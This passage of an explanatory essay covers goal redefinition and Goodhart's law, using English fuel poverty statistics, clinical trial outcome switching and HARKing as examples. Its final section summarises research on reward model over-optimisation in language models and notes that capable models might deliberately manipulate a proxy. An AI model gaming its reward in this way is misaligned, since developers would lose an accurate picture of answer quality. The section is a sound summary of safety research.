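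A rise in prices therefore adds to the official count only if it pushes people below the poverty line and their homes are rated band D or worse. In 2025, 4.43 million low-income households, almost two-thirds of the total, lived in homes in bands A to C. Their median required energy cost was £1,760, which is more than 10% of any income below £17,600.

The department defines a household as low-income if it would be below the poverty line after paying its required energy costs. The number of these households grew from 5.82 million in 2014 to 6.79 million in 2025, partly because there were more households overall. Official fuel poverty fell over the same period because 2.5 million more of these households were in bands A to C.

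The official statistics did reflect the price rise in the *fuel poverty gap*, the reduction in energy costs that a household would need to stop being fuel poor. The average gap grew by 66% in real terms between 2020 and 2023. This showed that people who were still fuel poor had become much worse off, but the gap, like the headline count, leaves out everyone in an energy-efficient home.

In 2024, 9.9% of English households were officially fuel poor, compared with 28.7% of Scottish ones. Scottish law counts households that need more than 10% of their income for energy and would not have enough left for an acceptable standard of living, whatever their home's energy efficiency rating. Because the two countries define fuel poverty differently, these rates cannot show which has the bigger problem.

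### How a rebate can improve a home

The government's Warm Home Discount takes £150 off the energy bills of households on certain benefits. The efficiency rating used for the fuel poverty figures takes account of such discounts. If a home needs £1,500 of energy for heating, hot water and lighting, officials calculate its rating as though it needed £1,350. In 2025 this typically raised the rating of a band D home by 3.3 points on a scale of 100, which can be enough to move it into band C without any change to the building.

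From winter 2025/26, the government extended the discount to everyone who pays an energy bill and receives a qualifying means-tested benefit. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero projects that the discount will remove 574,000 households from the fuel poverty count in 2026, or 21% of the total, by improving their rating or lifting them over the income line. It is expected to reduce the number of households over the 10% line by only about 4%, from 7.0 million to 6.7 million.

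The official count is so sensitive because many homes are just below the boundary between bands D and C. About 80% of fuel-poor households were in band D in 2025. For a household near the boundary, £150 can change whether it is counted as fuel poor, even though it lowers the bill only slightly.

The department says that better efficiency ratings took around 153,000 households out of fuel poverty between 2024 and 2025, and that the main reason was the expansion of the discount. Someone who read only "energy efficiency" would probably imagine insulation. The discount helps people pay for heating but, unlike insulation, it stops helping if the government ends the scheme.

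### The government's case and its critics

The government has good reasons to care about the efficiency of homes. Low-income households in efficient homes need to spend £560 a year less on energy than fuel-poor households. A home that reaches band C through building work is unlikely to fall below it, whereas a fall in gas prices may last only a year. The department also argues that a fixed efficiency threshold makes it easier to see what its policies are achieving. Under the 10% rule, rising prices could hide the effect of a successful insulation programme.

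The 10% measure also has faults. In 2025, 7.63 million households were over the line but only 6.79 million had low incomes, so at least 840,000 of those over the line were not poor by the department's definition. A strength of both the official measure and the 10% measure is that they use the energy a household needs instead of what it buys, so a family that saves money by sitting in the cold does not look well off.

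The claim that prices are beyond the government's control is less convincing. During the crisis, the government introduced the Energy Price Guarantee, which capped the unit price of gas and electricity. This presumably helped poor people in band C homes a great deal, but that help could not lower the official count, which already excluded them. The measure therefore misses much of the benefit of lowering prices, as well as the harm from high ones.

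The UK government reviewed its fuel poverty target and official measure in 2025. Its consultation document, *Fuel poverty strategy review*, discussed amending the target and basing a target on affordability, but the government kept both the 2030 target and the measure. Most respondents wanted to retain the target, according to the government's response to the consultation. Those who opposed keeping it mainly thought it was unrealistic with five years to go, and wanted an ambitious but achievable target instead. They also complained that it ignored households in bands A to C that struggled to pay for energy.

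The UK government's *Fuel Poverty Strategy for England*, published in January 2026, partly accepts the critics' argument. It acknowledges that energy has become less affordable for millions of people regardless of the quality of their homes. It also adds an indicator for the median share of income that households need to spend on energy, but sets no target for it. In 2025 this share was 6.8% for all households and 14.9% for low-income ones.

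The strategy aims to lift around a million households out of fuel poverty by 2030. It says that 1.8 million may still be fuel poor, that 2030 is therefore not "the end goal", and that the government will consult on a new target. Yet the government could leave 1.8 million households in fuel poverty and still meet its legal target, which covers only homes that are reasonably practicable to improve. Whether it meets the target therefore depends largely on which homes officials place in that category. The strategy's technical annex illustrates which households fall outside it because of value for money or the characteristics of their property.

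Charities mostly accept the target but want more from it. Citizens Advice's *Response to the consultation on the fuel poverty strategy for England* supported an affordability indicator alongside the official measure because the gap between the two counts was growing. In *Fragile progress on English fuel poverty as millions remain under pressure*, the End Fuel Poverty Coalition prefers the 10% measure because it considers it easier to understand and usable across the UK. The charity National Energy Action was glad the government had not moved "the goal posts", but noticed that it now called 2030 a milestone instead of an end point.

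Age UK's *Lifting older people out of fuel poverty* (2026) points out that the strategy is designed to reach as many households as possible and does not give priority to those in the deepest fuel poverty. The measure encourages this because moving a home from the top of band D into band C takes a household out of the count, while moving one from band G to band D does not, though it may save its occupants far more money. In 2025, the year by which fuel-poor homes were supposed to reach band D, 477,000 low-income households were still in bands E to G. The share of low-income households in band D or better had hardly changed in a year.

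Edwards and Goodman (2023) argue more broadly, from ethnographic research, that treating fuel poverty as a technical problem makes the care of vulnerable people seem less like a political question. They also think policy expects people in fuel poverty to act as rational agents, when isolation and lack of mobility may prevent it. On this view, an affordability indicator would improve the statistics without addressing the main fault in the policy.

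In Wildavsky's terms, this looks more like an orderly retreat than a rout. The government explained its changes, its new objective does some good, and it publishes the figures that critics use against it. It has also kept the 2030 target even though it is proving difficult to meet. But the government has retreated a long way from its 2001 promise that people would be able to afford to keep warm, and now promises only that their homes will have a certain rating.

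### A charity that outlived its goal

Some organisations change their goals because they have succeeded. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity with volunteers all over the country, ran the March of Dimes campaigns to raise money to fight polio. In 1955 researchers announced that Jonas Salk's vaccine, which the foundation had paid for, was safe and effective. The foundation had achieved its main purpose and had to decide what to do with its staff, volunteers and fundraising skills.

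The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957). He expected the foundation to survive, partly because many volunteers already saw it as more than a polio charity. In 1958, it took up birth defects.

Anyone could judge the foundation's record on polio by the number of cases, so the foundation had no need to disguise it. The English government, by contrast, gave up the 2016 target before anyone could judge the result. The foundation also had the means to reach its old goal and had used them successfully, so it did not change its goal for lack of means.

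The foundation's means still influenced what it did next. It had a nationwide fundraising organisation and needed a cause for it. An organisation meant to save as many children as possible might have chosen something other than birth defects, or might have closed and left the money to others. The new goal was also less definite than the old one. Polio is one disease and a vaccine can prevent it, but birth defects have many causes, and there was no obvious point at which the foundation could again say it had succeeded. If Warner and Havens are right, this put the foundation at greater risk of goal displacement than before.

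### Carrying out the policy and missing the purpose

Organisation researchers use the word *decoupling* for a gap between what an organisation has formally adopted and what actually happens. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) reviews research on two forms of it. In *policy-practice decoupling*, an organisation adopts a policy to satisfy outsiders but carries on as before. In *means-ends decoupling*, it carries out the policy faithfully but does not achieve the policy's goal.

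A company might announce a scheme to recruit more disabled people and then never use it, which would be policy-practice decoupling. If it ran the scheme as planned and trained every manager but still recruited no more disabled people, that would be means-ends decoupling. An inspector who checked only whether the scheme was running would detect the first problem but miss the second.

Jabbouri and colleagues describe two real examples. In one, the partners in a research and development consortium put substantial resources into a joint project that still missed its goal. In the other, the UK police service adopted part-time working, but part-time posts increased only marginally.

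They argue that means-ends decoupling has become the more likely form. Governments, auditors and campaigners now monitor organisations more closely, which makes it harder to adopt a policy and ignore it, so organisations put more effort into carrying policies out. But carrying out a policy helps only if the policy works, and monitoring compliance cannot establish whether it does.

Frank Wijen, one of the researchers they draw on, suggested in 2014 that closer control can even make the problem worse. He was writing about sustainability standards for businesses such as farms, where it is hard to tell what causes what. Standard-setters can increase compliance by writing precise, uniform rules and rewarding those who follow them. But a precise rule may suit one farm and be useless on another, so farmers can end up complying better and achieving less. This is close to Merton's third step, except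 that here the standard-setters cause the rigidity on purpose.

The evidence that means-ends decoupling is becoming more common is fairly weak. Jabbouri and colleagues searched one database for articles from 2000 to 2021 that used the vocabulary of decoupling. They found 219 and dropped 105 at the first screening as not relevant enough. A search like this collects cases in which researchers had already noticed a gap between means and ends, so it can help explain how such gaps arise, but it cannot show what proportion of faithfully executed policies fail. Researchers may also have become more interested in the subject even if the problem has not grown.

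Home insulation in England shows how difficult it can be to tell whether an agency has replaced an outcome with an activity. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports 4.8 million efficiency measures installed through government schemes since 2013. According to the figures it cites, insulating cavity walls typically reduces gas use by 8%, and insulating solid walls reduces it by 16%. Between 2020 and 2023, the median share of income that low-income households needed for energy rose from 11.0% to 16.2%. At 2023 prices and incomes, they would have had to cut their energy costs by about a third to return to 11.0%. Even if contractors had insulated every solid wall in the programme perfectly, most of the households living there would still have been worse off than before the price rise.

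They might have been warmer, though. People in inefficient homes tend to use less energy than they need according to the official model, probably because many of them cannot afford to heat the whole house. After insulation, some may choose a warmer living room over a lower bill. Their gas use would then fall by less than an engineer would predict, and a study of gas meters would make the insulation look disappointing, even though it had achieved the aim of the 2000 Act.

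## Choosing the criterion of success after seeing the results

Researchers who measured both gas use and indoor temperature could call home insulation a success if either one improved. They might be right in both cases, but using two measures makes it more likely that they can report a success, and readers who hear only about the one that improved cannot allow for this.

Clinical trials provide the best evidence on this practice, because researchers are supposed to write down their criterion in advance. This criterion is the *primary outcome*, the measurement by which they will judge the treatment, such as deaths within a year. They usually list several *secondary outcomes*, such as blood pressure or days in hospital. *Outcome switching* means reporting a trial on outcomes other than those specified beforehand. In the most worrying version, the primary outcome shows no effect but another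 outcome does, and the researchers present that one as primary. The available means here are the results themselves, so the researchers adopt a goal they have already reached, while the malaria programme adopted one it only expected to reach.

### How often chance produces a success

Researchers conventionally call a difference between two groups statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. A useless drug therefore has a 5% chance of a significant result on any one outcome. If a trial has ten independent outcomes, the chance that none of them is significant is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance of at least one significant result is

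1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If 100 trials of useless drugs each measured ten independent outcomes, about 5 would find a significant result on the primary outcome, but about 40 would find a significant result on at least one of the ten. About half of these false positives would make the drug look harmful, since the usual test counts differences in both directions. A researcher looking for a benefit would have a 2.5% chance of finding a false one on any single outcome and about a 22% chance across all ten, about nine times as high.

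Real outcomes are rarely independent. Patients who have fewer heart attacks also tend to spend fewer days in hospital, so the second result partly repeats the first. The table gives the chance of at least one significant result among ten outcomes, assuming normally distributed test results and the same correlation between every pair.

| Correlation between outcomes | Chance of at least one significant result |
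|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 1 | 5% |

Correlation between outcomes concentrates false positives in fewer trials, but the average stays at one for every two trials. Among trials with at least one false positive, the average number is 1.2 if the outcomes are independent and almost three if their correlation is 0.8. A trial with several false positives can look especially convincing, because related outcomes agree.

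Even a single outcome can give researchers several chances to find a favourable result, because it can be defined in different ways. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. Depending on the definition, the odds ratio ranged from 0.23, a very large difference between the groups, to 0.94, almost no difference. The reanalysis did not show that the original researchers had picked a convenient definition, but they could have done so and still truthfully called their primary outcome "bleeding".

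Researchers can legitimately test ten outcomes. If they set the threshold at 0.5% for each, the chance of any false positive falls from about 40% to about 5%. If they keep the usual threshold but report all ten, readers can see that one success in ten is weak evidence. Readers are misled only if they think there was only one test.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Public registries let researchers make a dated record, in advance, of the outcomes they plan to measure. According to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), two of these registries, ClinicalTrials.gov and the ISRCTN Registry, opened in 2000. In 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors made it a rule that a trial would be considered for publication only if it had been registered before it started.

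Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had a registry entry before publication.

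In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to make one of those outcomes primary, between 12 and 14 trials (48% to 56%) would have counted as successes, depending on whether the two actual successes were among the 12. That is close to the earlier rate, which fits the idea that the earlier researchers chose their outcomes after seeing the results. Kaplan and Irvin could not check this because they did not have the original plans of the earlier trials.

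They considered several other explanations:

- The later trials might have compared drugs with stronger alternatives. But the share that used a placebo was similar, at 60% before and 64% after.
- Industry might have had less influence. But 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry funding or donated medicines, which would normally be expected to favour positive results.
- Ordinary care had improved, so a new drug had less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain part of the drop.
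- NHLBI was more involved in designing the later trials, and may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain.

The dates in their tables raise another difficulty. Of the 25 later trials, 18 began before 2000, so their researchers registered them partway through, when registration could no longer prove what the original plan had been. The two groups also come from different periods of medicine. All but one of the earlier trials began in 1988 or before, and all the later ones began in 1991 or after.

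The earlier trials also differed in the type of outcome they used. About half used a measurement such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with four of the later ones. This doesn't seem to explain the drop, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the share that found a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Registration remains a plausible cause, but, as Kaplan and Irvin say, their data cannot establish it.

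### Checking reports against plans

Researchers can register an outcome and then not report it. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each of the 67 published reports with the protocol (the detailed plan) from before the trial or, if that was unavailable, with the registry entry. They judged the reports by CONSORT, reporting guidelines that all five journals were listed as endorsing. CONSORT allows researchers to change outcomes if they say so and explain why, so the team counted declared changes as correct.

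The researchers had specified 97 primary outcomes across these trials and correctly reported 76% of them as primary. In 13 trials, at least one primary outcome was missing from the report. Only 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes appeared. The reports also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial.

The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials that broke the rules:

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
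|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter. Only one letter led to a formal correction of a trial's outcomes, in the *BMJ*.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that it lacked space for every outcome. This second claim is hard to reconcile with the number of outcomes authors had added. The journal also said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but this took the team between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals* objected that outcomes chosen in advance can turn out to be wrong, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". They were right, but CONSORT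 already allows for this by asking authors to declare their changes.

A companion paper, *COMPare: Qualitative analysis of researchers' responses* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), analyses the replies that 20 groups of trial authors sent to the 23 published letters. One group had measured depression and anxiety at several points over two years. Goldacre and colleagues counted 21 undeclared outcomes in that trial because they treated each time point separately, which the researchers said exaggerated the problem. Each time point does give a treatment another chance to succeed, but a patient's scores at 9 and 12 months are likely to be similar, and the researchers had reported all of them. The total of 365 therefore probably overstates how much freedom researchers had to choose a favourable outcome, though the figures for missing primary outcomes do not have this weakness.

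### How common switching is

The best recent estimate comes from *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023), which examined a random sample of 292 trials completed at German university medical centres between 2009 and 2017. In 55% of them, a primary outcome changed after the trial began. Many of these changes were small, such as a more detailed description of how to measure the same thing. In 23% of the trials, researchers made a major change by adding or dropping a primary outcome, or swapping it with a secondary one. Only 2 of the 161 reports on trials with any change mentioned it.

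In 14% of the sample, the only changes were between versions of the registry entry. The latest version matched the published report, so a reader who compared the two would have found no discrepancy. This is like rebaselining a project and then comparing it only with the new plan.

Estimates of how often primary outcomes change vary with the definition of a change and the trials examined. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* combined 70 earlier articles and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a primary outcome discrepancy, but found that another similar article could plausibly report anything from 10% to 68%. *Incidence of Primary End Point Changes Among Active Cancer Phase 3 Randomized Clinical Trials* found changes in 19% of 755 cancer trials. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found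 them in 49% of 212 trials.

The practice also occurs outside randomised trials. *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias in interrupted time series studies* covered studies that track an outcome before and after a change in health policy or services. Of 42 such studies, 31 had at least one discrepancy between the planned and reported outcomes.

All of these figures include innocent changes. To look for bias, one can count how often a change helped researchers report a significant result. Prieto and colleagues cite one study in which 19 of 23 assessable discrepancies did so, and another in which 54 of 82 did. In *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, only 6 of 16 did. These shares are hard to interpret because nobody knows what they would be if every change were innocent. Prieto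 and colleagues also cite a study of 389 trials in which those with a changed primary outcome reported larger effects, as one would expect if some researchers were choosing their best results.

### Changing the hypothesis to fit the results

Researchers can also keep their measurements and change what they claim to have been looking for. The psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". His paper *HARKing* (1998) defines it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it beforehand.

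Suppose researchers test a headache drug and register pain after 24 hours as the primary outcome. The drug has no effect at 24 hours but seems to help at two. If they report pain at two hours as primary, they have switched outcomes, changing the measurement that decides whether their prediction came true. Now suppose they stick to 24 hours but notice that the drug seems to work in women under 40. If they write an introduction explaining why hormones should make the drug work in young women, and present the trial as a test of this idea, they have changed the prediction itself. This is called HARKing, or hypothesizing after the results are known. Someone with the registry entry can easily spot outcome switching but may miss HARKing, because the paper still reports the registered outcome.

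The two practices can overlap. According to Rubin's *When Does HARKing Hurt?* (2017), one form of HARKing is failing to report an original hypothesis that the results did not support. Researchers who drop the failed outcome along with the failed hypothesis have done both.

A blog post titled *The Costs of HARKing* compares HARKing to shooting at a barn, painting targets around the bullet holes and claiming to be a good shot. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the hypothesis may well be true. The drug might really work in young women. But the researchers got the idea from the data, so the same data would have fit it whether or not it was true, and they need new patients to test it.

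Kerr suspected that the costs of HARKing exceed its benefits, but called the question complex. Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, is more sceptical about the costs. He argues that critics have misconceived some of them, wrongly blamed HARKing for others and lack evidence for the rest. He also thinks critics neglect the protection that comes from peer review and public access to data. That protection depends on what readers can see. If researchers publish the results for every subgroup, readers can judge the hormone theory for themselves, whenever the researchers thought of it, but they cannot tell how many other groups were tried if they see only the results for young women.

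### What makes a change harmless

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change the outcome they measure. A blood test may turn out to be unreliable, or too few patients may return for a scan. Whether the change biases the result depends first on what the researchers knew when they made it.

In a blinded trial, researchers do not know which patients received which treatment until they unblind the data at the end. If they change an outcome before then, they cannot simply pick the one on which the drug did best. PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for resistant high blood pressure, relied on this argument in its response to COMPare, which said that all the reported outcomes had been listed before unblinding. Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT requires authors to declare any change made after a trial begins. Changing an outcome before unblinding is a good defence against the charge of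 picking the most favourable result, but researchers still have to declare the change. Readers need to know about it to judge whether the blinding worked, since side effects can reveal who is taking the drug. In the many trials that are not blinded, the safest time to change an outcome is before anyone has measured it.

Readers also need a dated record to confirm when a change was made. PATHWAY-2 had different outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov in February and July 2015, and neither set matched the protocol of June 2015. Ethan Ludmir, a radiation oncologist who worked on the study of cancer trials, told Healio that published protocols should include a record of changes from the start of the trial to its completion (*Changes to primary endpoints of phase 3 cancer trials common but markedly underreported*, 2023). The published report should mention the change too, because few readers will search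 old registry entries.

A Chinese trial of an AI system for educating heart patients meets these conditions fairly well. The published protocol, *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management*, explains that the researchers dropped blood pressure, blood fats and blood sugar from their secondary outcomes on 28 September 2025. They had no central laboratory, and some patients could not return to the hospital, so the measurements would have come from different places under different conditions. The first patient to receive the education had enrolled on 10 July, and the earliest of these measurements was due three months later, so the researchers could not yet have seen any of these results from that group. The change still adjusted the trial's goals to what the researchers could measure consistently, and the trial will now provide less evidence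 about whether the education improves patients' physical health.

Researchers who change an outcome after seeing the results can limit the harm by also reporting the original outcome and labelling the new one as exploratory. Similarly, when Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes at the end of their own study, they said that these were not in the original protocol and explained why they had added them.

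Even a criterion that researchers choose in advance and never change can be a poor one. One of the 30 earlier heart trials, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, could detect the harm done by drugs for irregular heartbeats because its primary outcome was cardiac death or arrest. If the researchers had chosen a regular heartbeat instead, they could have followed their plan exactly and reported a success.

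## How goal redefinition relates to Goodhart's law

A regular heartbeat is usually a good sign, but it became misleading when doctors started using drugs to produce it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its purpose once someone optimises it. It is also an example of goal redefinition, because doctors came to treat a regular heartbeat as proof that the drugs worked. The two problems often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

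### What Goodhart and Campbell claimed

In the early 1970s, central banks increasingly tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. There are several measures of this amount, which differ in the bank deposits they include. Each country tended to choose the measure whose relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation, had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen.

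The economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that any regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In his own account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and says he never expected people to use it seriously.

Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns genuine statistical patterns that depend heavily on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. Suppose people keep their spare money in one kind of account, so the total in those accounts rises and falls with spending. If the central bank restricts that kind of account, customers may move their money to another kind and spend as before. The total tracked spending only while customers had no reason to move their money.

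Some of the breakdown may have come from how central banks chose the measure. They picked the one whose relationship with inflation had looked most stable, and the best-looking of several candidates often owes part of its record to luck. That relationship would probably have weakened somewhat even if nobody had made the measure a target.

The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics. Campbell's law is that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it measures. Campbell (1976) published it in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, but he had presented a version of the paper in May 1974, so he may have had the idea before Goodhart. He was also more pessimistic than Goodhart, who said only that the measure would stop being informative. Campbell thought the process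 being measured would suffer too. If a school spends all its time preparing for one test, the scores become a poor guide to what pupils know, and the pupils may also know less.

Many people know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (A target here is anything people aim at, not a particular level.)

### Optimising a measure and judging by it

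Let *U* be the purpose and *V* the measure. In the invented malaria programme, *U* is the number of deaths prevented and *V* is the number of nets delivered.

Under Goodhart's law, people still judge success by the original goal, *U*, but they work on a proxy, *V*, because it is easier to influence. *V* improves more than *U* does, so when they look at *U*, they find less progress than *V* led them to expect. Under goal redefinition, *V* replaces *U* as the standard, and nobody compares the two any more. If *U* was a reduction in malaria deaths, just as many people still die, but the record no longer shows the shortfall.

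In practice people often do one and then the other:

1. They substitute *V* for *U*. The malaria programme restates its goal as distributing nets.
2. They optimise *V*. In its second year, the programme looks for the quickest way to deliver more nets. It sends its lorries back to the villages near the main road, where many families already have one.
3. They judge the result by *V*. The programme delivers 300,000 nets, 43% more than in its first year, and reports its best year yet.

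Suppose deaths fall from 900 to 880 in the second year. That is one fewer death for every 15,000 nets, compared with one for every 2,100 in the first year. The ratio worsened because the programme optimised the number of nets, not simply because it had substituted nets for deaths as its goal. The programme missed the change because it judged itself by nets. If it had kept comparing nets with deaths, it would still have run into Goodhart's law, but it would have noticed and could have sent the lorries elsewhere.

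Goodhart's own account includes the third step. He writes that authorities with a target often want to show that they have met it. To claim a "success", they may change their own behaviour or choose not to intervene when they see the people they regulate manipulating the figures. A regulator that does this has started to judge by *V*, whatever its official purpose.

### Four ways a measure can fail

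*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people tend to lump together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

*Regressional* Goodhart needs nothing more than a noisy measure. Suppose an agency runs small trials of many anti-malaria projects and picks the one with the best result. Let *U* be how much better a project really is than the average project, and let *V* be how much better it looked in its trial. Then

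*V* = *U* + *E*

where *E* is the error in the trial. Assume that *U* and *E* are independent, and that both are normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. The agency picks a project with *V* = 2. We know that *U* and *E* add up to 2. Since they have the same distribution, neither is likely to have contributed more than the other, so the expected value of each is 1. On average, the chosen project is half as good as it looked.

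If the variances differ, the expected value of *U* is

*V* × variance of *U* / (variance of *U* + variance of *E*)

If the error has three times the variance of *U*, for example, a project that scores 2 has an expected *U* of only 0.5.

An agency that adopted the trial result as its criterion of success would record a 2. If it tested the same project again, the result would be 1 on average, because the lucky error would not recur.

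Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect cannot be avoided with any inexact measure. That is true of the selection, since the agency will sometimes pick the wrong project, but the agency can avoid the exaggeration if it knows how noisy its trials are. In the example, it could halve every result before reporting it, and its reports would then be right on average.

The regressional effect also has a limit. A project that scores 4 has an expected *U* of 2, so choosing a higher *V* still gets the agency more of what it wants, but expected *U* rises only half as much as *V*. With the other three mechanisms, raising *V* further can do no good or even do harm.

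*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when people push a measure beyond the range in which they learnt how it relates to their goal. For example, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Someone who had studied this relationship only near the ground could not rely on it to find strong wind at the greatest possible height.

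*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the intervention itself changes the relationship. A developer might have an accurate model of the wind in a valley and build windmills wherever the model shows strong wind. But windmills slow the wind, so building enough of them makes the model inaccurate. The drugs for irregular heartbeats are another example, because they changed the heartbeat without making the heart healthier.

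*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone else with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example, which they call "supposed", of British officials in colonial India who offered a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the money. Business offers better-documented cases. *Goals Gone Wild*, by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, describes how employees of the disk-drive maker Miniscribe met their shipping targets in the late 1980s by sending customers bricks.

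Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a proxy and the optimiser's intended goal to collapse. The goal itself does not change in any of the four mechanisms they describe.

### Over-optimised reward models

Developers of language models run into Goodhart's law when they train a model to give answers that people like. They cannot ask a person about every answer, so they collect a limited number of comparisons in which people say which of two answers is better. They then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these preferences. The language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, and *over-optimisation* happens when its scores keep rising while the answers get worse.

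*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this carefully. Having people judge all the answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of this model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

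They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers to a question and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In *reinforcement learning*, the developers adjust the language model so that it produces higher-scoring answers. To measure how far each method had moved the answers from those of the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Their formulas use its square root, *d*.

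In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell. These formulas fitted the curves well:

- best-of-*n*: gold reward = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and *β* how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Their values depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. The gold reward peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) for best-of-*n* and at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1) for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

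Suppose, for illustration, that *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

| Answers to choose from | *d* | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, picking the best of 60,000 answers would be hardly better than picking the best of four. But the proxy score grows roughly in proportion to *d*, so it would rise by more than half between 150 answers and 60,000.

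Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, one of the four variants. A proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Regressional Goodhart cannot explain the fall by itself, because under the assumptions of the worked example the purpose always improves along with the measure. They found less over-optimisation with larger proxies and with more data. Training the proxy on fresh comparisons during optimisation should also help. Under some simplifying assumptions, doing this *k* times would add *βd* log *k* to the gold reward in reinforcement learning.

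Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their language models were versions of GPT-3, which are very weak by the standards of 2026, and were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that their formulas might break down for more capable systems.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation also happens when developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. The study used how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers as its gold standard. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in *d*, the shape Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-*n*, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall seem better established than the exact curve.

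Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, the average improvement in the true reward is at most

*σ*√(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*))

where *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, *σ* is how much answers vary in quality, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. While *K* is the smaller of the two, more optimisation can help. Once the logarithm is smaller, the data set the limit and further optimisation cannot raise it. More data raise it very slowly. If 2*pM* grows from 1,000 to 1 million, the limit rises by only about 41%.

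They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They call this a real-world annotation setup, though the preferences still came from a model instead of people. Their formula also describes a ceiling that never falls as *K* increases, so it can explain why further optimisation stops helping, but not why it does harm.

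In their review of recent work, Aouad and colleagues say that developers can reduce over-optimisation by combining several reward models or by making the proxy more pessimistic, the subject of a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues. But they also cite a 2026 theoretical paper by Marklund and colleagues, in which an agent that optimises over a large enough range of outcomes will very probably end up with a catastrophic one.

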